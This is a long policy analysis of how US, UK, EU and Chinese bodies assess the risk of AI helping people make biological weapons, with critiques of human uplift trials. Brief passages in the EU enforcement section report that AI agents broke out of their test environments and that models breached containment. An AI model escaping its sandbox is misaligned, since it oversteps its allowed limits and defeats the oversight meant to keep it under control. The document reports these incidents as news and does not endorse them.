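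The sentence about dual-use technology predates the 2024 edition. A summary of the 2023 edition by WTTL, a trade newsletter, lists the same four fields but warns of novel biological "weapons" instead of "threats". ODNI dropped the sentence in 2025 and brought it back in 2026, adding that advances in the four fields could also make accidental releases more likely. The fields were the same as in 2023, even though AI models had gone from trailing biologists on many laboratory questions to beating them. The analysts probably reused the old list, so it is weak evidence of what they thought about AI.

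The sentence's absence from the 2025 edition is also weak evidence, because that edition had no general section on technology or weapons where the sentence would naturally have gone. ODNI arranged it by actor, with criminals and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The edition discussed Chinese biotechnology mainly as an economic challenge.

ODNI's 2026 report gave AI its own heading, which may be why Defense One chose the headline *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The text under that heading is mostly about combat and economic competition. ODNI wrote that AI has "the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". The phrase appears in a discussion of the defence industry, next to hacking and uncrewed vehicles, though taken literally it could include biological weapons.

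The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, also listed AI and biotechnology together without connecting them. HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* quotes the agency's list of technologies that are "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict", which starts with those two and continues with quantum science, microelectronics and others.

### Estimates about governments

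ODNI used estimative words much more often when it wrote about other countries' weapons programmes. The table gives its main statements on biology.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | "Probably possesses capabilities relevant to" chemical and biological warfare | "Most likely possesses" such capabilities | "Probably possesses" chemical and biological weapons capabilities |
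| Russia | "Probably" able to produce and use pathogens and toxins | Chemical and biological threat "is expanding" | "Probably" able to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins |
| Iran | "Probably" able to produce and use pathogens and toxins | "Very likely aims" to continue research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes | "Had not abandoned its intention" to do such research before the war that began in February |
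| North Korea | "Probably" able to produce and use pathogens and toxins | "May use" chemical or biological weapons | "Continues to pursue" pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases |
| New biotechnology | "Could enable development of novel biological threats" | No statement | "Could lead to novel biological threats" |

On the Directive 203 scale, "probably" means the same as "likely", and "very likely" means 80–95%. "Most likely" isn't on the scale. Because China either has these capabilities or doesn't, the phrase must mean more than 50%, but it could mean 60% or 95%. ODNI didn't explain why it moved from "probably" to "most likely" in 2025 or why it moved back a year later. It didn't print the scale in either edition, so a member of Congress who didn't know the scale would have had to guess what the words meant.

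All these estimates are about what governments have or want, not whether they will attack. Many also treat chemical and biological weapons together. The 2025 statement about North Korea, for example, would be true even if the country used only a nerve agent. In 2026 ODNI wrote that North Korea "may use" its chemical weapons and didn't repeat the warning about biological ones. The change could reflect new intelligence or an edit to make the wording more precise.

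The statement closest to a forecast of a biological attack is ODNI's 2026 judgment that Russia "probably will continue to abide" by the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its war with Ukraine changes significantly. On the Directive 203 scale, "probably" leaves a 20–45% chance that Russia would break the norm even without such a change.

It would be very surprising for an intelligence agency to say that in one clause near the end of a section on weapons. The figure covers three kinds of weapon, and Russia had already used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine, so most of the risk might have come from chemical weapons. The analysts may also have used "probably" loosely. If they thought there was a 97% chance that Russia would keep to the norm, they should have written "almost certainly".

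ODNI didn't rate its confidence in any of these judgments, but in 2026 it wrote that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect weapons programmes and follow their progress. A laboratory that uses AI to design proteins for medicine might look much like one that uses it for weapons, so the agencies could miss a change in the programmes they watch most closely.

### Terrorists and lone attackers

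ODNI did rank terrorist attacks by likelihood, writing in 2026 that the "most likely" attack within the United States was one by a lone offender already living there. Its examples included the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 and a 16-year-old who rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle and tried to stab the officer. It said al-Qaeda and the Islamic State still wanted to attack, but military pressure had weakened them and made large, complex operations less of a threat.

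ODNI's annual threat assessments for 2025 and 2026 don't mention terrorists seeking biological weapons. The 2026 edition includes information up to 14 March and discusses the Islamic State's Khorasan branch several times, but it leaves out the ricin plot that Indian police had linked to the group four months earlier. The analysts may have thought the plot was too crude to matter to the United States, or that the facts were still in dispute.

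Lone attackers are also the people uplift studies focus on, since few of them have scientific training or colleagues who do. If AI made biological weapons practical for novices, the most likely kind of attacker could become much more dangerous. But the attackers ODNI described chose vehicles and knives, which are easy to get and need no laboratory. Someone who wants to attack soon has little reason to spend months learning to grow bacteria, even with a very capable chatbot to help.

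According to Liberty Nation News (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment was still the latest edition in January 2026 and was largely concerned with "domestic violent extremists". That focus on who might attack doesn't show how likely they are to choose a biological weapon.

ODNI's silence doesn't necessarily mean it considers the risk negligible. The annual assessment focuses on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", so analysts could reasonably leave out something they expected in 2029. They might also leave out a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening, even though its expected harm could exceed that of all the lone-attacker threats ODNI described. ODNI also offers policymakers more information in classified briefings, where it may well have discussed AI and biology.

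### Ranking threats and asserting possibilities

Intelligence documents only partly rank threats. In 2024, ODNI warned that the order of its topics "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance", but it left this warning out of the next two editions. Its 2026 list of "top concerns" for the homeland began with organised crime, drugs and migration and ended with weapons of mass destruction. ODNI didn't say whether the list was ranked or, if so, whether by likelihood, severity or something else.

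Policy also influences what the analysts cover. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the 2026 edition followed a set "structure of priorities" (Gabbard, 2026). She apparently meant the one in President Trump's National Security Strategy, which she had just cited. The 2026 edition's foreword credits Trump with "sealing" the border with Mexico. The 2024 edition, written under Biden, had sections on climate change and health security, including the danger of another devastating pandemic. The 2026 edition has neither section. The president's priorities had changed, so the smaller space given to biological risks does not show that the agencies had become less worried.

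Some policy documents clearly fit the other half of the pattern, asserting possibilities to justify action. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes a warning by Kamala Harris, then vice president, that biological weapons made with AI's help "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She named the most severe possible outcome without saying how likely it was. Biden's case for screening synthetic DNA also cited a possible harm, though a less severe one, without giving its likelihood.

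However, the Commerce Department's NTIA report on open models recommended against restricting open weights and overstated how safe current models were. Policy documents may therefore tend to overstate whichever claim supports their recommendation, so someone who discounts only the alarming claims will underestimate the risk.

Intelligence analysts also assert possibilities. ODNI used "could" in its sentence about novel biological threats in both 2024 and 2026, as Harris did. The analysts' choice of words depended mainly on the subject. They used estimative words for government weapons programmes, where they can draw on decades of reporting, and "could" for new technology. In 2026 they also projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but missiles are much easier to count than people who might use a chatbot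 to make a pathogen.

In a 2024 paper, MITRE proposed indicators that government officials could track to spot threats from the combination of AI and biotechnology. The paper covers only whether AI could help someone create a biological agent, not how they would spread or use it.

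## The European Union, China and other governments

European Union lawmakers mentioned biological weapons in the preamble to the AI Act, their main law on AI, without estimating how likely an attack is. Under a code of practice that accompanies the law, the companies that build the most advanced models have to estimate the probability and severity of harm themselves. These companies know best what their models can do, but an intelligence agency knows far more about who might use those models in an attack.

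### How biological weapons entered EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". Lawmakers defined this as a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, for example through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health or security. Companies that offer these models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

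"Reasonably foreseeable" is a legal test that doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A builder can reasonably foresee a fire in a new house even though most houses never burn down. A biological attack could pass the test whether its yearly chance was 0.01% or 10%. The Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, which is clearer than the British glossary's "exposure to detrimental impacts". However, lawmakers set no minimum for either.

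The EU AI Act mentions biological weapons in recital 110, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, such as the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons.

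The lawmakers relied on other people's concern and didn't claim that AI had already lowered the barriers, so the recital doesn't show that they judged an attack likely.

### The Code's definition of CBRN risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list, but the Act still applies to any models with systemic risk that they offer in the EU.

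The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control over AI, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A signatory must assess CBRN risks even if it thinks an attack is improbable. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the Code's emphasis on biological risk isn't independent support for that report's conclusions.

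The drafters defined CBRN risk as the risk of "enabling" attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". The definition extends from design to release and use, so it is broader than most of the evidence, which is about planning and laboratory work.

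The Code's wording is also broader than that of the British assessment of October 2023, whose paragraph on weapons covered only non-state attackers. "Malicious actors" could include a government with a secret weapons programme. The Code doesn't define how large a change has to be to count as "significant", or specify whether companies should compare their model with a search engine, an older model or a rival's product. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and disagree about whether their models pose the risk.

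Small biological AI tools mostly fall outside these rules because the chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A specialised program that designed dangerous proteins wouldn't normally qualify, however well it did so. The Code partly covers this gap by listing a model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. A company would therefore have to consider what its chatbot could do with a protein design program, though the program's developer might have no duties under the Code.

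### How a company is supposed to estimate the risk

Before a company puts a new model on the market, it has to work through several steps for each specified risk:

1. Write scenarios in which the model leads to harm.
2. Gather information from outside the model, such as research papers, records of past incidents and interviews with experts.
3. Test the model, for example with exams or uplift studies.
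4. Trace the ways in which the model's abilities might lead to the harm in the scenarios.
5. Estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

The last step is the most unusual. Samwald and Bengio's drafting groups wrote that companies "will estimate the probability and severity of harm". The international panels, including Bengio's own, have avoided making that estimate for an AI-enabled biological attack.

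The companies can choose whether to give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and whether to use words or numbers. Samwald and colleagues gave three examples of acceptable formats: a single rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

The drafters didn't attach numbers to "unlikely" or say what period it covers. One company might use the word for a 5% chance over ten years, which is about 0.5% a year if the risk is constant. Another might mean a 30% chance within one year. Both could report "unlikely" and "high", although the second company's estimate of the yearly risk is about 60 times the first's. The British risk register avoids this problem with fixed periods and published percentage ranges.

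Numerical ranges would help only if they were reasonably narrow. If a company reported a yearly probability of 0.1–1% and damage of €10–100 billion, the expected damage could be from €10 million to €1 billion a year. A regulator might accept the lower figure but be very worried by the higher one.

The company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This comparison is useful for biology because a model can have dangerous knowledge that its safeguards usually keep from users. If the company thinks its safeguards cut the risk by 99%, the AI Office can ask what happens if someone gets round them.

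### What companies can't see

A company has to know something about attackers to estimate the probability of an attack. Samwald and colleagues listed the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the things that can affect the risk. They suggested learning about the outside world through methods such as web searches, literature reviews, incident databases and interviews. A company can do all of these well and still miss a group that intelligence agencies are watching in secret.

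Officials can partly make up for this by sharing what they know. Companies must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. Neither is an intelligence service, so the best evidence about attackers would presumably have to come from national agencies or bodies such as Europol, which supports police forces across the EU. Some of that evidence would be too secret to give to a company, particularly one based outside the EU.

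Companies also have reasons to bias their estimates. In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is reasonable, but it gives companies that want to sell their models a reason to avoid high estimates. She also suggested that industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be marketing, in which case some companies might prefer to sound alarming. A regulator who sees only the final estimate can't tell which motive was stronger.

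The rules offer some protection against this. Companies must explain their assumptions, describe how they ran their tests and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. These requirements make it harder to hide a worrying test result, but they do less to prevent overly optimistic estimates of how many people would misuse the model, because outside evaluators have no test for that.

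### Ability matters more than probability in the final decision

After estimating the risk, the company uses "systemic risk tiers", which it sets itself, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must define them by what the model can do, though it may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

A company must take its estimate of the probability of an attack into account, along with a safety margin for mistakes and uncertainty, but the estimate's importance is limited because no official has set a maximum acceptable probability. Two companies could place models with the same abilities in equivalent tiers, estimate yearly attack risks of 0.01% and 2%, and both declare the risk acceptable. Each would have to justify its decision to the AI Office, which could object.

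Relying on abilities makes sense because a company can test whether a model outperforms virologists but not whether a terrorist will try to use it. A rule based mainly on probability might depend on a number that was largely a guess. The drawback is that the danger can change while a model's capability tier stays the same. For example, the risk from a model would rise if a well-funded group started seeking biological weapons.

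On the burden of proof, Samwald and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". They wrote that companies will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Under the Code, as in the developers' own decisions of 2025, weak evidence about biological risk is a reason to do more work rather than assume that the model is safe.

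The amount of extra work is less clear. The drafters gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for evaluators to prepare, run and analyse most tests. Four weeks may be enough for a set of exam questions, but it is probably too short for a good trial in which novices do laboratory work. Companies can take longer, and for biology they may need to. If they treat 20 days as a target, they will tend to measure what the model knows instead of how much it helps people.

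A company can also skip some of the assessment if its new model is no more dangerous than a suitable older one. The new model's scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the older model's, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the comparison if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Later models must go through the full assessment before they can serve as the comparison. A model whose assessment was shortened therefore probably can't be the comparison for the next one, which should stop a company from approving a large increase in ability as a series of small ones.

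### Forecasts that the AI Office could check

Companies that sign the Code must also predict when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and must explain their reasoning.

For example, a company might forecast a 70% chance of having such a model by the end of 2027. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the company had one by then and 0.49 if it didn't. With enough forecasts, the AI Office could learn which companies tend to be surprised by their own progress. That would be useful for biology, where a company that reaches a tier earlier than it expected may not have the safeguards ready.

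These forecasts are about models, not attacks, so a company with an excellent forecasting record could still be badly wrong about how many people will misuse its products. But they are easier to score than most of the British judgments of 2023, because they have dates and the company must make its tiers measurable.

The public may not be able to score the forecasts. Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the safety framework that contains them, but the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what they send. If the AI Office published only overall results, such as how often forecasts were too late, outsiders would at least know whether to trust the method.

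### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

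The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models have systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, under which they must assess biological risk. However, the Commission's immediate worry was AI agents. It acted after some had broken out of their test environments, according to etailment's German report *EU-Kommission* (2026).

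Rhein-Zeitung reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failings such as inadequate safeguards. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. It can use these powers without showing that an attack is probable, because a company can break the rules just by assessing the risk badly.

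Virkkunen came closer to a judgment of likelihood in her interview, which the German news agency dpa published on 9 October. She said the risks were "currently" concentrated mainly in cybersecurity, but warned of more serious ones in future, including people using powerful models to develop biological weapons. British officials had ranked the dangers in a similar order three years earlier. Virkkunen gave no date or probability. She was also answering a journalist's questions while AI hacking was in the news, so her remarks are weak evidence of what the Commission's experts think about biology.

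The Commission appointed those experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026. On 23 November, they were still discussing the scope of their initial work on CBRN, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about models that had breached containment.

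The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment. This would let it check a company's claims about what information a model can provide, but it would still depend on others for evidence about attackers.

### Guidance on estimating biological risk

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company should own, monitor and check a risk. Separating these roles matters for biological risk because an estimate is more credible if the people who approve it aren't the ones who want to release the model. But the report doesn't explain how to calculate the chance of an attack.

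In July 2026, officials and companies also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing alternatives, including other models. The American NTIA had earlier used the same idea to judge open models.

Such a clause can make it easier to release a model when a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. Suppose an attacker needs only one model, and ten companies each offer one that could help. Each company could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would make almost no difference, although withdrawing all ten might prevent the attack. No company's estimate would show this combined effect, so the AI Office would have to assess the models together.

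The most detailed criticism comes from *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI argues that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and that their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. This would take little effort and would help, since even the UK AI Security Institute left the success rates out of its account of the protocol trial.

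GovAI also points out that companies have mostly evaluated models as ordinary customers use them. Some companies run trusted access programmes, in which approved users, such as biologists, may get a version with fewer restrictions. A low estimate of risk for the public version might not apply to the less restricted one. Approved users have passed a check, which should reduce the risk, but they may also be better able to act on dangerous advice.

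A standard format would make the companies' evidence easier to compare, but the companies still wouldn't know how many attackers there are. If the AI Office gave every company the same assumptions about attackers, differences between their estimates would at least reflect differences between their models. The assumptions could be wrong, but officials would be responsible for them and could correct them for every company at once.

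### China and other governments

China's government set out its approach in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in 2024 with a second version in 2025. It covers the misuse of knowledge about biological and other weapons. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. It isn't a government text, so its judgments about biological risk shouldn't be attributed to Chinese officials.

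As with the international reports, stronger wording in a later version wouldn't by itself show that Chinese officials think an attack has become more likely.

Chinese companies that sell advanced models in the EU also have to assess CBRN risk under the Act, just as American companies do. Virkkunen said several Chinese companies were among those that had to provide information, but she didn't say whether any of the questions concerned biology.

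Other governments have produced evidence, such as the Indian charges in the Delhi bombing. But a criminal case is not an official judgment of how likely a biological attack is, and neither is the nomination of an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

### The official wording compared

The British risk register is the only text in this table that gives a figure for the likelihood of an attack, and that figure covers attacks with or without AI. The table includes only the EU, the UK and the US, but other governments may have published on the subject too.

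| Text | Threat named | Actor feared | Likelihood wording | Severity wording | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues | AI that enables CBRN attacks or accidents | "Malicious actors" | None; companies must make the estimate | "Significantly increasing the potential impact" | "International approaches" |
| Virkkunen's 2026 interview in Rhein-Zeitung | Use of powerful AI to develop biological weapons | Terrorists, among others | A future possibility | More serious than current risks | None reported |
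| UK Annex B, 2023 | Use of AI to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks | Violent non-state actors | "Can"; no estimate | None specific to these weapons | Intelligence, research, expert insight and open sources, without footnotes |
| UK risk register guide, 2026 | The worst CBRN attack on the grid, with or without AI | Malicious actors in general | 1% or less over two years | 5 out of 5, "catastrophic" | A classified assessment |
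| US Department of Homeland Security, 2024 | Use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons | "All actors", according to the office's head | "Could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes | None in the passages that reporters quoted | Consultations with officials, companies, academics and think tanks |
| US annual threat assessment, 2026 | "Novel biological threats" from new technology; AI not named | Mainly governments | "Could" | None in that passage | Intelligence that readers can't check |

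## The studies and intelligence behind the conclusions

Official statements about whether AI helps people make biological weapons rest largely on a handful of experiments. In most of them, people wrote plans or answered questions, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. In a few, they did harmless laboratory work. AI made little measurable difference in the early written trials and a large difference in later trials. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without it.

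### Two trials from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

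Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than internet-only teams, whose plans averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference, so the models could have made plans moderately worse, moderately better, or neither.

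Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. Walsh (2024), in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the limitations of such studies, quotes an even firmer version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A study of twelve teams is too small to establish that there is no increase in risk.

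One of the models also refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. RAND was therefore testing the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about a model without them.

A team's composition seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models but knew little biology, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed this to careful reading of published science, not to the model. However, the plan skipped a formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and with the same deduction it would not have come first.

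OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had access to the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants did five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a weapon, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the other group. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

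That verdict depended partly on OpenAI's statistical method. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. Among 50 comparisons, a few will probably look significant by chance, so researchers often apply a stricter threshold. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, that would lower it from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

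Strict significance thresholds protect against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. A reader told only that the result was "not significant" would not know that the experts' scores rose by almost one point out of 10.

It's also unclear whether the experts gained more than the students because of their knowledge, the version of GPT-4 they used, or chance. The experts had a version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time struggling with its refusals.

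### Larger gains on paper

In 2025, Anthropic ran several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. These trials are the basis for the February 2026 international report's statement that AI had given substantial assistance on proxy tasks.

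Each group had 8 to 10 people, supplied by two outside contractors, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, including OpenAI, so it presumably didn't count the 2024 trial of GPT-4.

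Groups of nine give very rough estimates. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between two such groups would extend about 20 points either way. Only a large difference would be statistically significant, and significant differences in small trials tend to be overestimates.

Anthropic's trial improves on RAND's because its models were newer and didn't refuse requests. But a better plan may still not work. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

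Later models appear to help more. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's report about a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a virology trial. The control group scored 27% on average, while people who used Mythos Preview as an agent scored 68%. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand, but if they're right, even the better plans usually contained several critical errors.

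Outside researchers have also found a large effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had results from experts using only the internet, and the novices with language models did better than the experts on three of them.

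The interval starts at 2.63, so there is little doubt that AI helped with these tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing trial supports the same conclusion. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices could apparently have improved their scores by copying the model's answers. They couldn't do that in laboratory work, where they would have to carry out the advice by hand.

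### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more demanding test. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

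Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

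Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for finishing the whole central sequence also happens to end at 2.62, but that is a separate estimate.

If 20% of novices can do a task with only the internet, a ratio of 0.74 means that about 15% would succeed with AI, so the models would slightly hinder them. At 1.42, 28% would succeed, and at 2.62, 52% would. The interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a more than doubled success rate, so reporting either as the finding would overstate what the researchers know. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, which suggests a benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

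Some of the other results also suggest that AI helped. People with AI had a higher success rate than those without it on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although these steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who gets stuck early also misses the later ones. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner on average.

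Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy users of AI were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells, although the UK AI Security Institute had reported the opposite pattern from its internal studies.

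The results apply to models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was released on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. When helping to assemble DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A newer model might well avoid those mistakes, but it might help less with a novice's clumsy technique. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore can't be treated as a maximum for later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. No comparable trial with a 2026 model seems to have been published.

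*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot, the only other controlled laboratory test with much public detail. People with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common procedure using either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result and was mainly useful for letting researchers watch how people used the model.

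| Trial | Participants | Baseline | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of 3 researchers | Internet | Score for an attack plan, 1–9 | −0.22 points (about −1.2 to +0.8) |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy on written tasks, out of 10 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students; not significant after correction |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet | Score for an acquisition plan | Much higher scores, fewer critical errors |
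| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Internet | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, AI blocked | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, combined analysis | The same 153 | Internet, AI blocked | Success at a typical laboratory task | Ratio 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

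### What the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out

The finding that o3 outperformed 94% of experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows useful knowledge of virology in general, not knowledge of how to make a particular weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of an AI model called Beam, likewise distinguishes between "risk-relevant virology knowledge" and the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

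A model can outscore experts on these questions and still be unreliable, because the questions are extremely hard. The third-party notes on Mythos Preview give an expert baseline of only 22.1%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, so it still got over 40% of the questions wrong. A novice who relied on it would often get bad advice and might not notice.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. In the version used for Beam, 172 of the 279 questions require images, and the testers left these out. The resulting scores don't measure how well a model interprets photographs, which is one of the things a beginner in a laboratory might most want it to do.

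Hong and colleagues argue that a test like this can't predict how much a novice will benefit. The experts who wrote the questions described each problem in precise technical terms, and a novice may not know those terms or even realise that something has gone wrong. Novices also have trouble judging an answer or knowing what to ask next. No written test checks whether someone can keep a dish of cells free of contamination.

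For their own trial, the researchers chose models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. One was o3, which had outscored 94% of experts. Novices could consult it every day for eight weeks, yet about 95% of them didn't finish the central tasks. The tasks were different from the test questions, so this doesn't show that the test is wrong, but ministers shouldn't assume that a model that outscores 94% of experts can turn a novice into one.

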